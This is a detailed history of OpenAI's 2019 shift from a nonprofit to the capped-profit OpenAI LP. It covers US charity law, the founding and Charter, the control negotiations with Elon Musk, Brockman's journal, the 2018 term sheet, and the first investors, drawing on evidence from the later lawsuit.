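# The creation of OpenAI LP, the "capped-profit" company of 2019

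## OpenAI as a nonprofit, and the legal terms this history uses

On 11 March 2019 the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI, a nonprofit since its founding in 2015, announced that most of its staff now worked for a new company, OpenAI LP. The company could raise money from investors and promise both investors and employees a share of future profit up to an agreed limit. Any profit above that limit would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and said it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission.

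The nonprofit's legal name was OpenAI, Inc. In 2019 its leaders began calling it "OpenAI Nonprofit" and used "OpenAI" for the new company, which then had around 100 employees. The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025.

Much of the argument over the 2019 decision depends on what the nonprofit had already promised and what American law lets a charity do with its money and property.

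### What a US charity may and may not do

OpenAI Nonprofit was a specific kind of nonprofit, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute. Such a charity pays no federal income tax on its charitable work, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the IRS, the federal tax agency, requires it to operate exclusively for exempt purposes, such as charity or education. None of its earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. It may not campaign for or against political candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities.

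A charity can pay its staff and finish a year with money left over. OpenAI's bylaws required the board to find its top officers' pay "just and reasonable", and the IRS can impose a tax on an insider who receives more from a charity than they give in return. But a charity cannot pay out its surplus as profit, because it has no owners to receive it.

That restriction also limits how a charity can raise money. It can accept gifts and borrow, but it cannot sell shares in itself, so it has little to offer a backer who wants a return that grows with the organisation's success. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives, former OpenAI employees and others, describes the 2019 change as a way for OpenAI to raise equity capital on top of the donations and loans open to a nonprofit.

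The law restricts a charity's property as well as its income. Under the IRS's *Organizational test*, a charity must permanently dedicate its assets to an exempt purpose, so that if it closes, whatever remains goes to another such purpose or to a government for public use. An organization fails the test if its articles would give those remaining assets to its members, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* warns founders that if they later decide they do not want to run a charity, they may dissolve it but cannot take the assets back.

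A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so enforcing these rules falls mainly to state attorneys general. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives that state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The office can investigate excessive pay, self-dealing or the diversion of charitable property, and it can ask a court to remove directors, recover money or dissolve the charity. Two attorneys general had authority over OpenAI Nonprofit, because it was incorporated in Delaware and had its offices in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

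California's supervision of charities is thin in practice, though strong on paper. The state has about 135,000 registered charities, according to the California guide, and an audit can take from six months to a few years.

### The founding in December 2015

OpenAI's founders filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced the laboratory three days later. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, was research director.

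In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to develop digital intelligence in the way that would most benefit everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders argued that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on doing good, and that a nonprofit could build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. They also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the website that week. The version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

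Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, and three organisations (Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research) together pledged $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) claimed that his co-founders had proposed raising $100 million, and that he told them to announce $1 billion instead and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. The donations that arrived fell far short of $1 billion.

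In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had thought a public charity was the most effective vehicle for the mission. Their messages from 2015 show less certainty. In one reproduced in the open letter, Altman hoped that someone other than Google would develop advanced AI first, and imagined a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while its staff received "startup-like compensation if it works". This outlined both halves of the 2019 design. Musk himself wrote, according to the court filing, that the nonprofit structure was not "optimal" and that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI had an obvious reason to select that message, since Musk was suing it for abandoning the nonprofit form.

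OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, unlike a press announcement, has legal force. Its text is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity filed with California's attorney general. Under the purpose clause, the corporation must pay for work on AI, from research to distribution, the public must benefit from the results, and the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Another article irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to these purposes. The corporation has no capital stock, so it never had shares to sell to investors.

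The clause on openness is more guarded than the laboratory's name suggests. The corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", where "open source" means publishing software for anyone to use and modify. "Seek to" and "when applicable" leave the directors a great deal of discretion. The launch announcement was less guarded, promising that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish and that the laboratory would share any patents with the world. The Associated Press reported in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption said it would regularly release its results and share software under open source licences, but also that it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. In January 2016, a month after the launch, Sutskever had already suggested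 in an email to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, an idea the announcement did not mention. Musk agreed, according to the court filing.

The certificate doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or humanity. Later accounts often confuse it with later documents. The Delaware Department of Justice, for example, describes OpenAI as a corporation formed in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The open letter of April 2025 quotes articles of incorporation that do contain such wording, so OpenAI must have amended the clause before then. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017 instead stated its goal in nearly the same words as the 2015 announcement, including that it was free of a "need to generate financial return".

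The board controlled the charity. The bylaws of January 2016 allowed between one and seven directors, who were also the corporation's only members and had the exclusive right to elect and remove directors and to amend the bylaws. (Under the certificate, the corporation has no members, but the inconsistency made little practical difference because the same people held the power either way.) Donating did not give anyone a vote. The IRS recognised the charity's tax exemption in November 2016, effective from the day of incorporation.

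### The Charter of April 2018

The line about all of humanity comes from the Charter, a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, eleven months before it announced the new company. In it, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares what the systems can do with what human workers can do, regardless of whether the systems think or understand. It is imprecise, because there is no agreed list of economically valuable work, and "most" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the wages paid.

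OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but it would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others reach the same outcome.

Under the heading of broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" matters because a laboratory that built AGI would hold a good deal of power whatever it did next. People quote the next sentence most in disputes about the company: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In the sentence after that, which is easier to overlook, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and undertook to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise the broad benefit. With hindsight, that reads like preparation for 2019, when employees and investors first acquired a financial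 interest.

The Charter's most unusual passage commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. For a company with investors, the commitment could mean giving up the chance to build AGI first when it was close to doing so. The commitment does not apply to a careless rival, however far ahead, and the Charter names no outside judge of whether a project is value-aligned or how likely it is to succeed.

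The Charter also moved away from OpenAI's 2015 position on publishing. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it now expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

In 2018 the Charter was a public statement of intent. It gained contractual weight the following year, when the investors and employees of OpenAI LP signed agreements that put it ahead of their own returns. The partnership no longer exists, but Delaware's attorney general required the successor company to use the Charter's principles as a condition of not opposing the 2025 restructuring. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published for OpenAI, does not repeat the undertaking to stop and assist, although Altman does expect periods when OpenAI must collaborate with other AGI efforts before going further.

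### Partnerships, fiduciary duties and public benefit corporations

"LP" stands for limited partnership, not limited profit, as TechCrunch noted on the day of the announcement. The word "limited" refers to liability for debts. Cooley GO's *Limited Partnership (LP)* describes two classes of partner. A general partner manages the business and is personally liable for all its debts. Limited partners contribute money, or sometimes work, and take no part in management. They can lose what they contributed, but creditors cannot normally take their other property. American venture capital funds often take this form, so OpenAI's likely investors already knew it well.

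Limited partners are protected from liability in exchange for leaving control of the business to others. Under § 17-303 of the Delaware Code (2019), a limited partner who takes part in control can become liable, though only to outsiders who reasonably mistook that person for a general partner. In OpenAI LP, the investors and employees were limited partners, and the nonprofit was general partner through a company it controlled. This structure let a charity with no shares to sell run a business in which other people held a financial stake.

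A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for the benefit of another person or a stated purpose rather than for oneself. Lawyers owe one to their clients, company directors to the company and its shareholders, and the directors of a charity to its charitable purpose. By default, a general partner in Delaware owes this duty to the partnership and the other partners, which in OpenAI's case would have meant owing it to investors. But the Delaware Code explicitly allows the partnership agreement to change this default, which let OpenAI make the Charter the partnership's primary obligation.

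A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. If a laboratory finishes a profitable system and then comes to doubt that it is safe, a charity's directors should consider only the charitable purpose, even if no profit ever results. A PBC's directors may also hold the system back, but they have to weigh the shareholders' losses. The open letter opposing the transfer of control of OpenAI to a PBC argues that only shareholders could sue the PBC's board over the balance it struck, and that they would have every reason to push it towards profit.

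The term "public benefit corporation" (PBC) has different meanings in California and Delaware law. In California it means a nonprofit, the usual form for a charity, and the for-profit type is called a "benefit corporation". The PBC that replaced OpenAI's capped-profit structure in October 2025 is a for-profit company under Delaware law.

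## The search for a way to raise billions, 2017 to early 2018

In 2017 OpenAI was training software to play Dota 2, a video game with professional teams. The software learned by playing against itself, and it kept improving as the researchers gave it more computing power. In an email to Musk on 12 June, Sutskever estimated that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster of machines 10 to 100 times larger than before. He explained that extra machines had previously only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, which helped little, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, which let them run one 100 times bigger in about the same time.

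OpenAI (2024) published that email and another, from 12 July, in which Sutskever estimated what the idea would cost. OpenAI had about 600 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training neural networks, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. He wrote that OpenAI's hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but that there was reason to believe that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

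The $10 billion figure came to be treated as firmer over time. Sutskever had offered it in his July email as a ceiling for hardware alone, without a calculation. By November the founders were telling Musk that they would eventually have to raise $10 billion, and in its 2025 court filing OpenAI described that sum as what Altman, Brockman and Sutskever estimated AGI would require. The figure should not be read as precise, since the same email forecast that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But even a much smaller sum would have been out of reach. OpenAI's tax return for 2017, one of the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), lists income of about $33 million. In a motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) put its donations from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, roughly one seventy-fifth of $10 billion.

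On 11 August 2017 the software beat some of the world's best players at the one-against-one version of the game. Musk wrote to the others that night: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports Brockman's later testimony that the win convinced everyone that computing power was the key resource and that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for it. The founders had already begun to question the nonprofit structure. In December 2016 Musk had told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake. In July 2017, during a conversation about merging with the chip startup Cerebras, he told Brockman that the nonprofit might no longer be the right form, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed a nonprofit until the end of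 2017, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date.

Most of this record comes from the lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. The emails, texts and notes were written at the time, but the two sides chose which ones to quote and where to cut them. OpenAI wrote its commentary on them as a defendant arguing its case.

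### A benefit corporation, and Musk's terms

The founders first considered a for-profit company alongside the nonprofit. They called it a "B-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces the notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk wanted to move to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was a "B-corp or C-corp" (a C-corp is an ordinary American company). He added that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". In a court filing, Musk's lawyers had quoted the words about philanthropy but not those about corporations, although they acknowledged that the founders were discussing a for-profit arm. Sutskever disliked the idea of an ordinary company next to the nonprofit because it would not be "beholden" to the mission, and he preferred a new entity that would be.

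Agreeing on who would control the company proved much harder. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and his co-founders, told him in August that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept an initial period of two or three years before power was shared. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company. Later that month Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, asked whether to keep withholding the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to. *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* recounts Brockman's testimony that when he and Sutskever proposed shared control at a meeting that August, Musk "stormed around the table" and threatened to cut off the nonprofit's funding.

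Zilis wrote on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent. His co-founders were willing to accept this. That month Brockman and Sutskever proposed a table of shareholdings that gave Musk 51.2 per cent and the other three founders 11.01 per cent each, with further shares for employees.

In an email of 13 September, Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors to the board, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". In its 2025 filing, OpenAI ended the quotation at "company". Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, and at 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But he also proposed that new directors would need the consent of all but one of the existing directors. His four appointees on the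 initial board of seven could therefore have blocked anyone from joining and kept their majority indefinitely.

Musk told the jury in 2026 that he had meant his majority stake to shrink quickly as investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract saying so. Altman also recalled that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI claims that Musk justified his share by saying he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

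On 15 September Birchall registered a Delaware public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" whatever he intended now, and that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

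Musk ended the talks the same day. He told his co-founders that they could leave or continue with the nonprofit, but that he would not fund it until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied to the thread that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk testified that his co-founders had gone back on an agreement and really wanted to own as much of the company as possible.

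### Staying a nonprofit

The remaining option was to keep the existing charity and hope for larger gifts. Zilis told Musk in September that Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the effective altruism movement, disliked the move to a for-profit and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed as it was. She said Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever were willing too, but knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else.

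According to OpenAI, Musk gave his terms for that guarantee in early October. He wanted two more board seats, a promise from both men not to quit for a time, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues away. They never accepted. They doubted donations could reach the sum they needed, and they feared binding themselves to the nonprofit while Musk built a competitor.

Musk was even more pessimistic about donations. In Brockman's notes of a conversation that November, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash and that people whose names were on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He also said donors would "run to the hills" if they saw the $10 billion figure. The founders decided to try raising donations anyway. Brockman estimated that they would need at most $150 million for 2018, and noted that more money would not speed them up at that point.

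On 31 January 2018 Brockman reported the results to Musk. The people they had approached had an "appetite" for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The stronger interest in investing was the practical case against remaining only a charity. Yet in the same email he listed "Try our best to remain a non-profit" among the ways to keep the "moral high ground", and wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". A version of that last phrase appeared in the Charter ten weeks later.

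### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a private journal during these months. Musk's lawyers obtained it through the lawsuit and used it to argue that the founders had assured Musk of their loyalty to the nonprofit while planning to abandon it.

The argument made by Musk's lawyers depends on the order of events. In September 2017, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), Zilis told Musk by email that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". On 6 November Brockman wrote in his journal, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The lawyers also quoted his conclusion after a breakfast with Sutskever, "we truly want the b-corp", and his remark that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Marc Toberoff,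 one of the lawyers, said there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances" and "personal self-enrichment". At the trial his colleague Steven Molo used the journal to suggest that Brockman and Altman were looking for a way out of the commitment while they were making it, Local News Matters reported.

OpenAI responded in January 2026 by publishing longer extracts. By its account, Brockman was working out how to answer Musk's demand that Brockman and Sutskever "commit" to the nonprofit. He thought it would be dishonest to accept and then create a company, so, OpenAI says, they did not accept. The next lines support this reading, because Brockman drafts a different answer to Musk, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) places the entry after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI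 would stay a nonprofit, and inserts the word "He" before "cannot say". The text OpenAI published has no "he" there, and the passage reads as preparation for a conversation.

The fuller text also shows how unsettled the three men were. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in the nonprofit, and felt it would be wrong to force Musk out. Altman cared most about keeping the other two motivated, and offered to work out a benefit corporation if the nonprofit would make them unhappy. Brockman ranked their options: a benefit corporation with a suitable control structure, then a nonprofit with a lot of funding, then quitting to do something of their own.

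Brockman also wrote of Musk, "The true answer is that we want him out." He expected that if they went ahead with a for-profit, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about wanting one without him. OpenAI maintains that the founders had shared this preference with Musk and his staff, which is hard to reconcile with Brockman's use of "correctly".

Brockman asked himself "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in an entry that Roytburg dates to September 2017. He thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". *What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote the question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. That timing would cast doubt on his sincerity, whereas if he wrote it during the share negotiations, he was a founder weighing an offer. In November, under the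 heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions". His stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that fraud would be hard to show unless the founders had explicitly promised Musk never to create a for-profit subsidiary. The November entry is poor evidence of such a promise, since in it Brockman resolves not to make one, but it is much better evidence that he knew Musk was not fully informed. No jury has decided between these readings. The jury in May 2026 found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the substance of his claims, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk's legal war with OpenAI ends in utter defeat* explains.

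### Tesla and the token sale

By November 2017 Musk was pressing for OpenAI to become part of Tesla. OpenAI says this would have come with an immediate budget of a billion dollars, growing exponentially. Altman could "imagine a way that works", but Sutskever did not want Tesla to be the only strategy, and OpenAI says its staff did not want to work at Tesla. In September, when they discussed buying Cerebras through Tesla, Brockman and Sutskever had already objected that a company with a duty to maximise its shareholders' return might not do what was best for OpenAI's mission.

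Musk returned to the idea at the end of January 2018, with support from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom he had hired for Tesla the previous June. Karpathy thought OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete with Google on its existing funding. Publishing research without being able to compete might help Google, which could copy the advances at scale. Developing a product would distract OpenAI from research, he thought, and its investors might push it in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would speed up work on Tesla's self-driving system, and the extra car and truck sales would pay for AI research. Musk agreed and forwarded Karpathy's argument to Brockman and Sutskever.

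In its 2025 filing, OpenAI presented "for-profit pivot" and "cash cow" as descriptions of Musk's proposal. Both phrases are Karpathy's, but he used "for-profit pivot" for a separate option that he considered less promising, in which OpenAI would build its own business. According to the same filing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever turned Tesla down because they did not want to hand AGI to an entity that Musk controlled.

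The founders had meanwhile considered an initial coin offering (ICO), a public sale of newly created digital tokens to raise money. OpenAI claims that in mid-January Musk agreed to a $10 billion ICO, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, and told his co-founders that they had solved their long-term funding problem. If so, he changed his mind within weeks. In an email on 31 January, he wrote that he would not support an ICO because it would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. Brockman replied that the others had been coming round to the same view. OpenAI's claim matters to the dispute because, if true, it means Musk accepted a for-profit subsidiary in principle four months after telling his co-founders to commit to the nonprofit or leave.

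### Capital, equity and control

The founders sincerely believed that they needed far more capital. Sutskever made the case in June and July 2017, before the quarrel and long before any lawsuit, and Musk agreed with him about the costs, though they disagreed about much else. But they were worried about future costs. Sutskever's immediate request was for less than $20 million, and in November Brockman did not think that extra money would speed up the work. Donations could have kept OpenAI running for a while, but the founders doubted that they could keep it from falling far behind Google.

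The evidence that Brockman and Sutskever wanted equity is equally good, and includes both a private journal and their own admission to Musk in September. Equity could also help OpenAI keep its staff. Brockman told Musk in January that OpenAI lost people to competitors "pretty much only" over pay. That might justify giving shares to staff, but it does not explain why a founder asked what would take him to a billion dollars.

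Fear of giving one person control best explains why the other founders turned Musk down. They refused their largest donor's terms twice, even though they thought they needed billions. Zilis had recorded this fear in August, well before the talks collapsed. But the motives are hard to separate, because Brockman expected Musk's terms to hurt his own finances as well as his freedom. Musk accused the others of wanting too much of the company, though he had sought more than half the shares himself.

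### Musk's resignation

In his email of 31 January, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing unless that changed. Brockman answered that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering, an effort that led to the partnership's term sheet that August. At a farewell meeting on 20 February, Musk told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla and, by OpenAI's account, encouraged them to try to raise the billions a year that he thought they needed. His resignation from the board took effect the next day.

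At the trial Musk said he began to lose trust in the team around 2017. In November 2018 he gave a different explanation to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the game company Valve, writing that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could find the resources to be an effective counterweight to Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Both may be true, and his angry email of September 2017 supports his court testimony. But he wrote to Newell more than five years before he sued, when he had no legal case to support.

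Musk kept some ties to OpenAI after he left. Zilis asked him that February whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI to keep information flowing. He told her to, and said he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. She later joined OpenAI's board, and Musk kept paying the rent on its offices until 2020. Altman testified that Musk's departure made people at OpenAI wonder how they would raise money without him, and whether he would "take a vengeance on us or something".

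## Drafting the partnership and finding investors, 2018 to early 2019

When Musk left, OpenAI lost its largest donor just as it was planning to grow quickly. Brockman's January 2018 email, which OpenAI later published, mentioned Altman's fundraising idea and listed what the laboratory had to build within three years: custom AI hardware, a "massive AI data center" and the best software team. He wanted 100 staff by the end of 2018, 300 a year later and 900 by the end of 2020.

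Altman's idea soon became a plan for a funding round. In an April 2018 email, one of the trial exhibits described by The Verge, Zilis told Musk that the first round would probably be "largely" money from Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who had pledged money to the nonprofit in 2015, with perhaps some from companies. OpenAI was therefore already looking for investors in the month it published its Charter. Zilis sent Musk another update on the round in July.

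According to OpenAI's 2025 court filing, the board spent 2018 considering a change that could attract $10 billion and still protect the mission. The filing links the decision to the rising cost of computing power and skilled staff. OpenAI released GPT-1, its first large language model, in mid-2018. GPT-3, released two years later, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop. The board could not have known that figure in 2018, but Sutskever had been predicting exponential growth in hardware spending since the summer of 2017.

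Altman gave Musk a shorter explanation in an October 2022 text message, writing that he and his colleagues "saw no alternative" because they needed so much capital and still wanted a way to "give the AGI to humanity". That overstates it a little, since they had considered a benefit corporation, a merger with Tesla and a token sale, and had rejected each for reasons of control or credibility.

### The term sheet of August 2018

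On 31 August 2018, after Musk had left the board, Altman emailed him a four-page term sheet for a limited partnership and asked for feedback. A term sheet summarizes the main conditions of a proposed investment, which the parties usually discuss before lawyers draft the binding contracts. Michael West Media's *Musk testifies he didn't read 'fine print' about OpenAI* dates this one to August 2017, but the exhibits show the 2018 date.

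The document invited investors to become limited partners in OpenAI LP. In a large purple box at the top, marked "Important warning", OpenAI described the investment as high-risk and advised investors to view it "in the spirit of a donation". The rest summarised how OpenAI might earn revenue and commercialise its technology, whom its directors had to serve, and how it planned to raise money. According to SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know That AI* (2026), OpenAI was seeking $10 billion.

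The conditions were unusually harsh on investors. OpenAI's duty to its principles and mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and it might never make one. If it did, it could reinvest all of its cash flow in research without owing the limited partners anything. The fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's directors would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners".

The Verge's description gives no figure for the profit cap in this draft. When OpenAI announced the partnership the following March, the cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.

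Altman wrote in the covering email that his "current thought" was to take no equity, because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want equity if it turned out that OpenAI was not going to build AGI but was going to build "something valuable". The exception makes sense given the warning in the purple box, where OpenAI said it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. On that view, equity would be worth having mainly if OpenAI failed to build AGI and became an ordinary successful company. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had never held any equity.

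### Registration in Delaware

OpenAI formed the partnership on 19 September 2018, nineteen days after Altman's email and almost six months before the public heard of it. OpenAI's court filing gives the original name as OpenAI L.P., while Musk's 2024 complaint gives it as SummerSafe, L.P.

Registering the partnership made little information public. To create a limited partnership in Delaware, the founders file a short certificate naming the partnership, its local agent and its general partner. They do not have to name the investors or file the partnership agreement, which contains the financial terms. If Musk's complaint is right about the name, someone searching the register for "OpenAI" would not have found the new company.

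The nonprofit created the partnership without changing the purposes in its 2015 certificate of incorporation, which it kept for more than a year after the announcement. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI dates the amended version to April 2020. The new purpose clause adopted the Charter's language about AGI benefiting all of humanity, and replaced the promise to seek to "open source" the technology with one to seek to "distribute" it.

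### How Musk's side responded to the term sheet

Zilis forwarded the term sheet to Birchall, Musk's money manager, on the day it arrived. Birchall replied that it was a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He said he was a "super fan of capitalism", but doubted that the plan fitted OpenAI's story of a "noble cause for humanity". He also asked whether Altman had offered Musk a board seat, or would. The reply came out at the trial, and The Verge's reporters quoted it in the live coverage accompanying Lawler (2026), *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up in the Musk*.

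The terms were unusual, and "plain vanilla" describes them poorly. In an ordinary partnership the managers owe duties to the investors, and few investors would sign a document that let the managers withhold all profit indefinitely. Birchall argued more convincingly that investors would still care about making a profit, however severe the warning, and that OpenAI would find it harder to present itself as a purely charitable project. Critics made much the same objection in public the following spring.

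Musk testified in 2026 that he had read only the document's headline and "did not read the fine print". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, pointed out that it was four pages long. Savitt also suggested that this testimony differed from Musk's earlier sworn account of what he had read, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

The question affected both Musk's credibility and whether he had sued in time. California allows three years to bring a fraud claim, counted from when a reasonable person would have become suspicious, and Musk filed the federal lawsuit in August 2024. In its motion, OpenAI argued that he had known the key terms of the for-profit company by 2019 at the latest.

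Musk's lawyer Steven Molo replied by showing the jury another email from Altman about the draft, which Zilis had forwarded to Musk. In it, Altman wrote that "all investors are clear they should never expect a profit" and referred the reader to the purple box. Musk testified that he "assumed he meant what he said". Molo's point is fair whether or not Musk read all four pages, because a warning meant to discourage investors would have reassured a donor, as would the clauses that put the mission first. The Verge describes nothing in the sheet from which Musk could have known how large the company would become or how much its investors would eventually expect from it.

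Musk acknowledged at trial that he had not objected to the capped-profit structure when Altman proposed it. Savitt then reminded him of earlier testimony that OpenAI would not be breaking its promises as long as it capped investors' profits. "It depends on how high the cap is," Musk answered, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). That answer shifted his complaint from profit itself to the amount of profit. When Savitt asked whether he knew the cap on Microsoft's investment, Musk did not seem sure.

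### "Billions per year immediately or forget it"

In November 2018, Musk told Gabe Newell by email that he still gave OpenAI some financial support and heard from Altman every few weeks. In one surviving update, dated 17 December, Altman described OpenAI's progress in Dota, robotics and language, and said he was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. He offered to talk about fundraising but preferred not to put that in an email, so the written record of what he told Musk about the partnership is probably incomplete.

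Altman mentioned in passing that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". He did not say whether this included money investors had already promised. Either way, OpenAI was not close to running out of money three months before it announced the new company.

Musk's reply on 26 December was much bleaker. Without a dramatic change in execution and resources, he wrote, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He compared OpenAI to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which he considered hopelessly behind his own, SpaceX. Altman replied that OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the capital but was moving too slowly, and added, "None of us want to be Bezos here!" Musk was not persuaded, but the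 two agreed to meet in Puerto Rico later that week.

OpenAI has emphasized this email. In its published timeline, it says Musk told his former colleagues to raise billions a year, and it quotes the phrase in its 2025 court filing, at the start of its account of why the partnership came about. But Musk wrote the email more than three months after OpenAI had formed the partnership, so it cannot have prompted the decision. He had said something similar at his farewell meeting in February, which would support OpenAI's argument better. He also did not recommend a for-profit company in the email, which reads more like a dismissal than advice. The email is still awkward for Musk because he had received the term sheet in August, and his objection in December was that OpenAI would raise too little money.

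### The first investors

In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI named two investors, Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures, and said there were others. Khosla Ventures is the venture capital firm of Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor and early backer of Square and DoorDash.

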